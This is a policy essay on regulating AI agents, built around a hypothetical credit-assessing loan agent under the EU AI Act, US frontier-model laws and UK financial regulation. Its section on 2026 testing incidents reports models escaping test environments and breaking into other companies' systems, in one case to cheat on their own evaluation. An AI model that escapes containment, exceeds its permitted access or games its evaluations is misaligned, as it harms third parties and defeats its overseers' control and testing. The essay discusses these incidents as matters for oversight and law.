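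In the new regulation, the European Parliament and Council blame missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A provider that follows the standards can presume that its system complies. Without them, it has to decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope a regulator agrees. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extension to August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

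The regulation also contains a grace period. If at least one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the EU market before the relevant date, other units of the same type and model may stay on sale without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. A software firm could therefore release its loan agent in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without meeting those duties. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but systems for private lenders have no such deadline.

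Critics disagree about what the delay achieved. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU only postponed the problem. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement of the Act, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read the postponement as a general pause.

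Raposo is largely right about the high-risk requirements, which the regulation barely altered. But the regulation did make a useful change to the AI supply chain. If another firm turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. It can be fined if it doesn't. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Whether the delay solves the problem that prompted it depends on the remaining standards, which most providers still can't use with a year to go.

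### Classifying the loan agent

The loan agent starts in the class of systems with transparency duties, because explaining early repayment does not involve evaluating anyone. Nannini and colleagues place customer service agents in this class by default, but note that the agents become high-risk if a firm integrates them into credit decisions.

Collecting payslips is a less certain case. If the agent only checks that the documents are complete and passes them on, the provider could argue that this is preparatory work, but would have to document that argument before release. The argument fails once the agent assesses the applicant's credit and recommends a limit, even if an officer can reject the recommendation. Assessing credit is a listed use, and it is also profiling, which rules out the exception for low-risk tasks.

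| What the loan agent does | Class | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about loans | Transparency duties | Customers must know they are dealing with AI |
| Only collects and checks documents | Probably not high-risk | The provider documents why |
| Assesses credit and recommends a limit | High-risk | Articles 9 to 15 and conformity assessment, from December 2027 |
| Sets the limit and pays out | High-risk | The same duties, and perhaps a new assessment |

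The last step doesn't change the agent's class, which is the same whether an officer studies each file or reads a log the next morning. The Commission must consider autonomy when it adds new uses to the list, but once a use is listed, more autonomy doesn't move a system into a higher class. Instead, autonomy has to affect how the class's requirements are met. For example, risk management for an agent that pays out should consider wrong payments, and oversight has to work without a person approving each case.

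The lender may also acquire new duties by changing a setting. Suppose the software firm assessed the agent as a tool that makes recommendations to an officer, and the lender then lets it pay out on its own. If that change affects compliance and the original assessment did not cover it, the lender has substantially modified the system and legally becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties. A small lender could take on these duties, which were designed for a manufacturer, without realising it. A lender also becomes the provider if it uses a chatbot intended only to answer questions to judge creditworthiness.

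Official guidance on these boundaries was due in February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the European Commission did not release its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for public consultation until 19 May. The draft runs to 167 pages, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and covers only whether a system is high-risk. Separate guidelines are to explain what providers and deployers must then do. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the draft is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

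### One agent, many purposes

The scheme works best when a system has a stable purpose that its provider can name. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that a single set of detailed rules can't fit general-purpose AI, because the same tool can perform many functions with very different risks. They also doubt that regulators could monitor enough outcomes to rely on performance standards, and are sceptical of liability for similar reasons. They recommend management-based regulation, in which firms must find and control the risks of their own uses while regulators check how well they do it.

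It is difficult to classify a general office assistant by its purpose, because users can change that purpose. Suppose a provider advertises an assistant for drafting letters and summarising files, and a loan officer uploads an applicant's bank statements and asks whether she can afford to borrow £5,000. The assistant can answer, and the officer may rely on the answer. The software hasn't changed, but the officer is now using it to judge creditworthiness. If this becomes the lender's practice, the lender has probably given the tool a high-risk purpose and made itself the provider. The national authority would have trouble finding out, because the change took place in a conversation.

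The firm could respond by splitting the loan agent into two systems, a chatbot subject to light duties and a credit assessor subject to heavy ones. This is sensible if the two are separate. But if the chatbot passes on a note that the customer "seemed worried about money", and the assessor lowers her credit limit in response, the supposedly low-risk system has influenced the credit decision. Agents are useful partly because they connect tasks in this way, so fully separating the two systems may make them less useful to the lender.

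The Act already includes part of Coglianese and Crum's remedy, management-based regulation. Article 9's risk management process and the Act's quality management duties require a provider to run a process but don't prescribe each precaution. These duties apply only once a system is classed as high-risk, and a provider that has to name a use in advance may miss the office assistant altogether. Requiring risk management for every general-purpose tool would close this gap, but it would also burden thousands of firms that use such tools to write letters.

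### An agent has no category of its own

The AI Act still does not define agents, but the Omnibus added the term to an annex, which lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies for which independent assessors can seek designation. This helps authorities match assessors to technologies. It creates no special duties for agents, and the loan agent does not need an outside assessor in any case.

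Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour during operation. Its help service described its thinking on agents as preliminary. The draft risk management standard does require providers to consider autonomy and adaptiveness. The paper cites a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Most of the draft standards were confidential, so outsiders could not check this conclusion against the full texts.

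### Drift and substantial modification

A conformity assessment describes a system at a particular moment. Behavioural drift, a gradual change in what a deployed agent does, can make that description wrong.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

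This works well for visible events. If the software firm replaces the underlying model, it knows the date and can compare the two versions. It also works for planned learning. The firm might record that the agent will remember which document formats cause errors and ask for better copies, within limits the firm has tested.

The agent that gives lower limits to people with late payslips is much harder to classify. Nobody planned the change, and it may affect accuracy and bias enough to put compliance in doubt. The definition doesn't require a person to make the change, so a court could treat the drift as a substantial modification. But the drift didn't happen at a single moment. The first lower limit may have been an ordinary judgement, and the pattern may have become clear only after 500 cases. It is also unclear who modified the system if the software firm designed the memory and the lender's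 customers supplied its contents.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The conclusion is persuasive because the Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs that help identify substantial modifications and maintain suitable accuracy. A provider that can't tell how the agent's behaviour has changed can't show that its original assessment still describes the agent customers deal with.

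The word "untraceable" limits the claim considerably, because an agent may change and still comply if the provider can follow the changes and has planned for them. The legal analysis also concerns requirements that don't yet apply to credit systems, and no court has tested it. The argument is strong for an agent with an open-ended memory that nobody inspects, but much weaker if the provider stores each version of the memory and can restore an earlier one.

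The software firm could make drift easier to trace by keeping 1,000 old applications as a fixed test and running them through the agent every month. If applicants with late payslips got limits 2% below those of otherwise similar people at release, and 20% below six months later, the firm could find the likely cause by removing the agent's recent memories in batches until the gap closes. This only works if someone thought to compare applicants with late and punctual payslips.

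The grace period is another weakness. An agent that went on sale before December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only after a significant change in design. On a literal reading, an agent whose design stays the same might never have to meet those duties, even if its behaviour drifts a long way.

### Small errors in long tasks

An agent's risk also depends on how many steps it takes. Suppose the loan agent needs 100 steps to handle an application, including opening documents, reading figures, querying databases and filling in forms. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failure and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

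1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

Out of 10,000 applications, roughly 950 would contain at least one failure. With 1,000 steps per application, about 63% would. To keep the chance of a failure below 1% over 100 steps, the agent would need to fail on only about one step in 10,000, a tenth of the earlier rate.

Providers should read Articles 9 and 15 as calling for thresholds that cover complete tasks. A system with 99.9% accuracy might pass a threshold that the firm has set for single steps, but the applicant cares about the whole application. IMDA's advice to test the entire workflow is useful for the same reason.

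The 9.5% estimate assumes that steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Failures often have a common cause, such as a bank statement format that the agent always misreads, and these failures tend to occur in the same applications. If every step fails 0.1% of the time on average, but all 100 steps always fail together, only 0.1% of applications contain a failure. If no application ever contains more than one failure, the figure is 10%. The 9.5% estimate is therefore close to the worst case for the number of affected applications, if the 0.1% average is right.

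The formula is much less informative about the damage. An agent that misreads a monthly income of £1,800 as £18,000 at step 12 may carry out the next 88 steps correctly and still approve a loan the customer can't repay. The formula counts that as one failure, the same as a missing postcode. The same fault can also appear in every agent after a database changes its format, so the lender may have no failures for months and then thousands in a morning. Kaminski makes a related point about complex systems, in which many tiny failures coexist with a few enormous ones. An average failure rate is a poor guide to the enormous ones.

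An error may do no harm if something catches it in time. For example, the agent might detect that £18,000 doesn't match the payslips, or the payment system might block the transfer. A useful assessment therefore needs to measure how often the agent makes errors, how often something catches them, and how much harm the rest cause. Providers can estimate this by running complete applications many times, but the rarest and most harmful failures may not appear in any test of a practical size.

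### The case for keeping the categories

Nannini and colleagues believe legislators deliberately left out a special category for agents, and there are good reasons for that choice. The Act's definition of an AI system, which follows the OECD's, allows for varying levels of autonomy and for adaptation after release, so it already covers the loan agent. If legislators had written a separate definition around the agents of 2024, providers might already be designing products that fall just outside it.

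Fixed categories also give firms some legal certainty. The software firm can check Annex III before it writes any code, find creditworthiness on the list and budget for documentation and testing. If a regulator judged each system's overall risk case by case, the firm might get a more accurate answer, but only after it had built the product. The list also benefits applicants. The lender can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that its agent is unusually careful, because any system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is profiling her.

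The most practical part of the defence is that a provider can list what an agent is able to do, even if it can't predict what the agent will do. Nannini and colleagues make it the provider's basic task to inventory the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the loan agent, the entries would include reading bank statements, querying a credit database, emailing customers, changing account records and sending money. Each entry points to legal duties. Reading bank statements falls under data protection law, for instance, and assessing credit falls under the high-risk rules. The list also shows where to put hard limits outside the model, such as a maximum payment.

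The inventory is a good answer to the claim that nobody can classify an agent in advance. It works less well for agents that can browse the web or write and run their own code, because one entry may cover an almost unlimited range of actions. It also doesn't reveal harmful patterns made entirely of permitted actions. The loan agent's list includes setting credit limits and checking payslip dates, but it doesn't show that the agent will combine the two against people whose employers are slow with payslips. Part of that tendency may come from the underlying general-purpose model, which the software firm did not train and can test only from the outside.

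## Rules for the developers of general-purpose models

The company that trained the loan agent's model has no contact with applicants, but it is the only firm in the AI supply chain that can retrain the model. Some laws therefore place duties directly on the firm that trains a capable model, whatever other firms later do with it. These duties do not depend on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that trains two equally capable models has the same duties for both, even if customers use one to assess loans and the other to write poems.

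### Precaution and safety-critical industries

This approach draws heavily on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. With AI, the worry is that some harms would be too large for governments to wait for them to happen and then learn from them. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, legislators may not get clear evidence of the danger until there is an attack.

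Precaution doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and delaying a useful model deprives people of its benefits. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a legal research institute, try to address these problems with a strategy they call radical optionality. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now but quickly build institutions, information channels and legal powers, because that work takes years and dangerous capabilities may emerge before it is finished. By their reasoning, a duty to report incidents is easier to justify than a duty to ask permission, since reporting is a small burden and helps a government decide whether to do more.

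The working methods come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Airlines have to name the people responsible for safety. They also have to report near misses, not just crashes, because crashes are too rare to reveal most of the dangers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) connects the EU's rules on who manages the risks of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

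### Compute, designation and size

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers that come from the most capable models and can spread through the supply chain. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model enters this class either if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) or if the European Commission designates it.

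A common rule of thumb shows roughly where that line falls:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use.

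A compute threshold is useful because the developer can calculate the figure before training ends, so duties can begin before anyone knows what the model can do. But compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and better training methods can let a later developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Designation partly makes up for this, because the Commission can also consider test results and the number of users, although it first has to notice the model.

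American legislators often also base duties on the developer's size. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends a similar test based on research spending, arguing that it spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. That is a reasonable argument about cost, but a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

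LawAI has also proposed a trigger based on compliance costs. A law would take effect only once an AI tool could do the compliance work cheaply and accurately, for example by checking a model for no more than $10,000 with error rates of at most 1%. This would help small developers. LawAI concedes that a government opposed to regulation could put off declaring that such a tool exists.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

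Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

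The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

A signatory with a systemic-risk model first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how the company will test for dangers and what level of risk it will accept. The Code singles out four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The company then tests each model against the framework and reports the results to the AI Office. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that signatories have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

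The Code's eighth commitment divides responsibility for risk within the company among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the model company, a board committee might oversee the whole process while the head of research owns the risks of a new model. A separate risk team would support and check her work, and an internal auditor would tell the board whether the arrangement works. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team needs computing power to run the model and test it.

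Most of this depends on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute and test results. Verification also needs reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a US federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits whose methods do not yet exist. The EU almost certainly faces the same problem, because it is asking for tests of the same dangers.

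### The AI Office's powers and staff

The duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists the Office's powers by article. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), call for corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for high-risk systems.

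The corrective measures range from new safeguards to a recall. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, publicly raised the possibility of recalls in September and told providers to "get their house in order". The Office has started with milder measures. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

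The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

If the model company fails to supply the documentation that the Act requires, the software firm behind the loan agent can complain through one of the Office's new channels. That gives the firm more leverage than it would have by only asking the model company, which is much larger, for the documentation.

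### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed containment failures.

The incidents are a hard test for the AI Act because it is product legislation. Many of its duties depend on "placing on the market", the moment when a provider first supplies a product in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that moment, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's reach is fairly clear when a company tests a model it already sells, but much less clear when the model is unreleased.

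A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because it meant the test to stay in a closed environment. The Commission could reply that a test is no longer a laboratory test if it reaches a working company's systems. The Act's wording partly supports the developer, because it defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins.

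The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". On this broad view, the duties begin with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and end when the provider retires the model. The Act gives this view some support, because a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen well before release. It would also make little sense to look for a danger like loss of control only after release.

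Legal scholars are less sure. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Winter, general editor of a legal commentary on the Act's model rules, says many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

The Commission has a stronger case on providers' duties than on remedies. It can't withdraw a model that never entered the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that even after a model is released, its provider can say that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problems. This would suit the testing cases better than a recall because it changes the conditions in which the model runs.

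The AI Office also has to learn about an incident before it can act. Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that a report the Act required from OpenAI about an incident in May is missing. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The reporting duty already existed in May, but the Office could not impose fines until August. Benifei complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

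Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded from the year's incidents that voluntary reporting was insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate. The RubyGems case especially supports the power to investigate. The EU already required reporting, but a regulator that relies on the developer for information may not notice when a report is missing. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

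### California, New York and the federal bills

The US has no comparable federal law, so states acted first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models (the most capable ones). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither lets the state block a model's release. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

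State laws define an incident narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definitions cover only events that cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, and cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. A model that broke into another company's systems without causing such harm or deceiving its developer might not trigger a report. California does, however, reach further inside a company than product law usually does, by requiring large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

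In July, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. It also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private audit market would take years to set up.

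Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor, addresses much of this criticism. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

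| Law or proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations or designation | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Can restrict, withdraw or recall; no general approval before release | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents | None | In force |
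| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to California's | Similar, with faster incident reports | None | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Frontier models; 10^26 operations in the July version | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent evaluation and a licence | Approval required before release | Introduced on 3 December; not law |
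| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft of 2 December |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the problem the incidents exposed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, so oversight would depend much less on when a model reaches the market. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Celeste Maloy, the draft's only Republican backer, says companies should show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would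 take 18 months to start.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will face the shortage of established methods that the Institute for Security and Technology described.

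### A safe model in an unsafe loan agent

Suppose the model company complies with all of these rules. It tests whether its model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, finds no unacceptable risk and publishes a careful report. The software firm then builds the loan agent on the model, and the agent starts giving lower limits to people with late payslips.

The model company had little chance of foreseeing this. It didn't know the lender's goal, what the agent would remember about earlier applicants or which employers issue payslips late. It may have thousands of business customers, and to run a useful fairness test for each one, it would need to know that business's data, its customers and the laws that apply to it. It could train the model to refuse all credit assessments, but that would stop careful lenders as well as careless ones.

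These rules also target a different kind of harm. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defined catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the loan agent wrongly cut the limits of 20,000 people by £500 each, it would withhold £10 million of credit through 20,000 separate decisions. That would be serious for the applicants and their lender, but far below the threshold.

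A model's safety report can even mislead the lender. Most firms in the Bank of England's survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about third-party systems, and a manager could easily take "this model passed its safety tests" to mean "our loan agent is safe". The tests cover what the model can do in general, while the agent's safety depends on the permissions, instructions and data that the software firm and the lender added.

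The model company's work still helps the lender when a fault comes from the model. If the model often misreads scanned tables, the company can warn every firm that builds on it or correct the fault in one place. It can do the same for bias. If 20 lenders use agents built on one model, and that model tends to treat untidy paperwork as a sign of unreliability, an applicant could face the same bias at all 20. No single lender would see the pattern, because each sees only its own decisions.

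### Dangers before deployment

Rules for models miss problems like those in the loan agent case, but the testing incidents show why rules for deployers can't replace them. Models broke into Hugging Face while their developer was testing them. Unlike in the loan case, there was no lender choosing a use for the models, no loan officer supervising them and no applicant. A law that applies only once a deployer puts a system to work would have had nobody to regulate except the developer.

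Theft is another danger before deployment. Someone who steals a capable model's files could use the model without the developer's safeguards, even if the developer never meant to release it. Only the developer can secure those files, which is why Article 55 requires cybersecurity.

These cases justify duties for the few companies that train the most capable models, though they don't show that 10^25 operations is the right threshold or that a government should approve every release. They also suggest that the duties should begin during training and testing, as the Commission says they already do. Some of what developers find then will matter to lenders too. According to Stan, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. A model with that tendency might also try to bypass a lender's payment cap, so the lender would want to know before connecting the agent to customers'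 accounts.

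## Sector regulators, outcome duties and permits

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but British lenders still can't use AI loan agents however they like. Consumer lending was regulated long before lenders used software, and the FCA can fine a lender that treats borrowers badly, whatever technology the lender used. People who favour sector regulation want regulators who know lending, medicine or transport to apply existing rules to AI, and legislators to write new ones only where the old ones fail.

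The approach comes from administrative law, under which a legislature sets broad aims and a specialist agency works out the details. An economic reason to intervene is that customers often can't judge what they are buying. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces British consumer law, made this point when Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November. The CMA said suppliers of agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and what could go wrong, so it expects suppliers to understand those risks and act on them.

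### The case for starting with existing law

A finance regulator already knows what an unaffordable loan looks like and which records to ask for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that regulators spent years applying sector rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits before ChatGPT. Like Coglianese and Crum, they consider generative models poor targets for a single set of rules because the uses vary so much. The uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size, and rules based on those features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang, Selbst and colleagues would rather regulate each use and its effects.

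Existing laws also tend to be technology-neutral, meaning they apply to an activity however someone carries it out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law from the 1970s, bans discrimination in lending whether a loan officer or an AI agent makes the decision, so it applies to agents without having to define them. Neutral rules also avoid the wait for new rules to take effect. British rules on treating borrowers well apply to the loan agent today, while the AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to credit assessment until December 2027.

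Another argument, which Reed and colleagues make against the AI Act, is that legislators who write detailed AI rules early will guess wrong. A requirement that suits credit scoring may be inappropriate for content moderation, and risks that nobody anticipated in 2024 can fall outside the Act's high-risk list.

Waiting creates uncertainty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that parts of the UK's technology-neutral regime remain untested and that official guidance on managing the risks of financial models predates widespread use of generative AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury over their approach, and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Some dangers, such as the break-ins during model testing, are also outside every sector regulator's responsibility.

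### The American approach and the Carolina Principles

The US federal government also prefers existing sector rules, and in 2026 it won international support for that preference. G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. *Three Incompatible AI Governance Models Now Have Multilateral Endorsement* (Nair, 2026) describes the principles as favouring research investment, commercialisation and existing sector rules over new, broad regulation. This is a commentator's summary of a diplomatic text, so it indicates a shared direction rather than a duty lenders would have to meet.

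Nair contrasts the principles with the EU's risk categories and with Chinese guidance that sets three levels of authorisation according to an agent's autonomy. The article's main claim, that none of the three models covers agents, is hard to reconcile with its own description of the Chinese guidance. The claim is more convincing about the US, where Nair cites a Congressional Research Service report that federal agencies have no specific guidance on agents. An American lender therefore knows it mustn't discriminate, but has to work out for itself what that requires of an agent that chooses its own methods.

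### Outcome duties and process duties

A process duty requires a firm to take specific steps, such as testing the loan agent before release and keeping its logs. An outcome duty is a legal duty to achieve a result, such as not giving customers loans they can't afford, and leaves the method to the firm. A lender that carries out every required test and still makes 500 unaffordable loans has met the process duty but failed the outcome duty. If it skips the tests but makes no unaffordable loans, it has failed the process duty and met the outcome duty.

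Regulators can check a process duty fairly easily, because a lender either ran a required test or didn't. But Reed and colleagues argue that compliance can turn into box-ticking, which makes AI safer only if legislators predicted the right processes. An outcome duty doesn't depend on that prediction, but it requires the regulator to define a good result and find out whether customers got it, often after the harm has happened.

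Reed and colleagues class the AI Act as mainly process regulation, but describe data protection law and UK financial regulation as outcome-based. Most of a deployer's duties under the AI Act are to take care, for instance by assigning competent staff and monitoring the system. However, Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend a system when monitoring shows problems as absolute, so the Act is not purely procedural.

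Outcome duties seem well suited to AI agents. If a lender can't predict how its agent will reach a goal, it makes sense to judge the results. The lender also can't defend itself by saying that no human chose the unlawful method, because the duty doesn't depend on the method.

### The Consumer Duty and senior managers

The main outcome duty for a British lender is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also monitor the outcomes customers get and fix problems.

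Monitoring outcomes could reveal that the loan agent gives lower limits to people with late payslips, although the Duty doesn't specifically require the lender to compare them with other applicants.

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager is personally responsible for a defined part of the business, and the FCA can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, confirmed that it would use the regime and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible for AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The compliance software company Aveni reports that David Geale, an FCA executive director, told the Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers.

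It is less clear which individual that would be. As Addleshaw Goddard points out, the regime doesn't prescribe a senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm decides who is responsible. The head of lending might assume that the technology chief answers for the agent's behaviour, while the technology chief considers it a lending matter. The lender can settle this in advance by making one of them responsible for the agent's decisions and giving that person the authority to switch the agent off.

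### The Mills Review and the regulators' statements

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, kept this structure. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform, but expected systems that act for people to put growing pressure on several existing regimes. A&O Shearman's summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, adds that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime will stay unchanged, though the FCA is likely to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

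Mills was less content with the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around the activities that financial law covers. The FCA is to review it within three to six months of the report, a period that ends in early January 2027. It can then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary or leave things as they are, as Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains. Although a leading defender of the existing framework, Mills also told the *Financial Times* that the FCA would need greater authority, and asked the government to examine whether general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under FCA rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

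The regulators then turned to personal agents, which work for consumers. On 30 October the FCA, the CMA, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a statement through their joint forum, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators will work together. In November a letter to ministers, DRCF (2026), set out what the regulators expect from firms that bring such products to market.

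The FCA published its own statement on agentic AI on 24 November, the day Muse launched. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with a regulated firm and its senior managers whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks in real time, including under stress. It is therefore not enough for the lender to say that its supplier tested the system.

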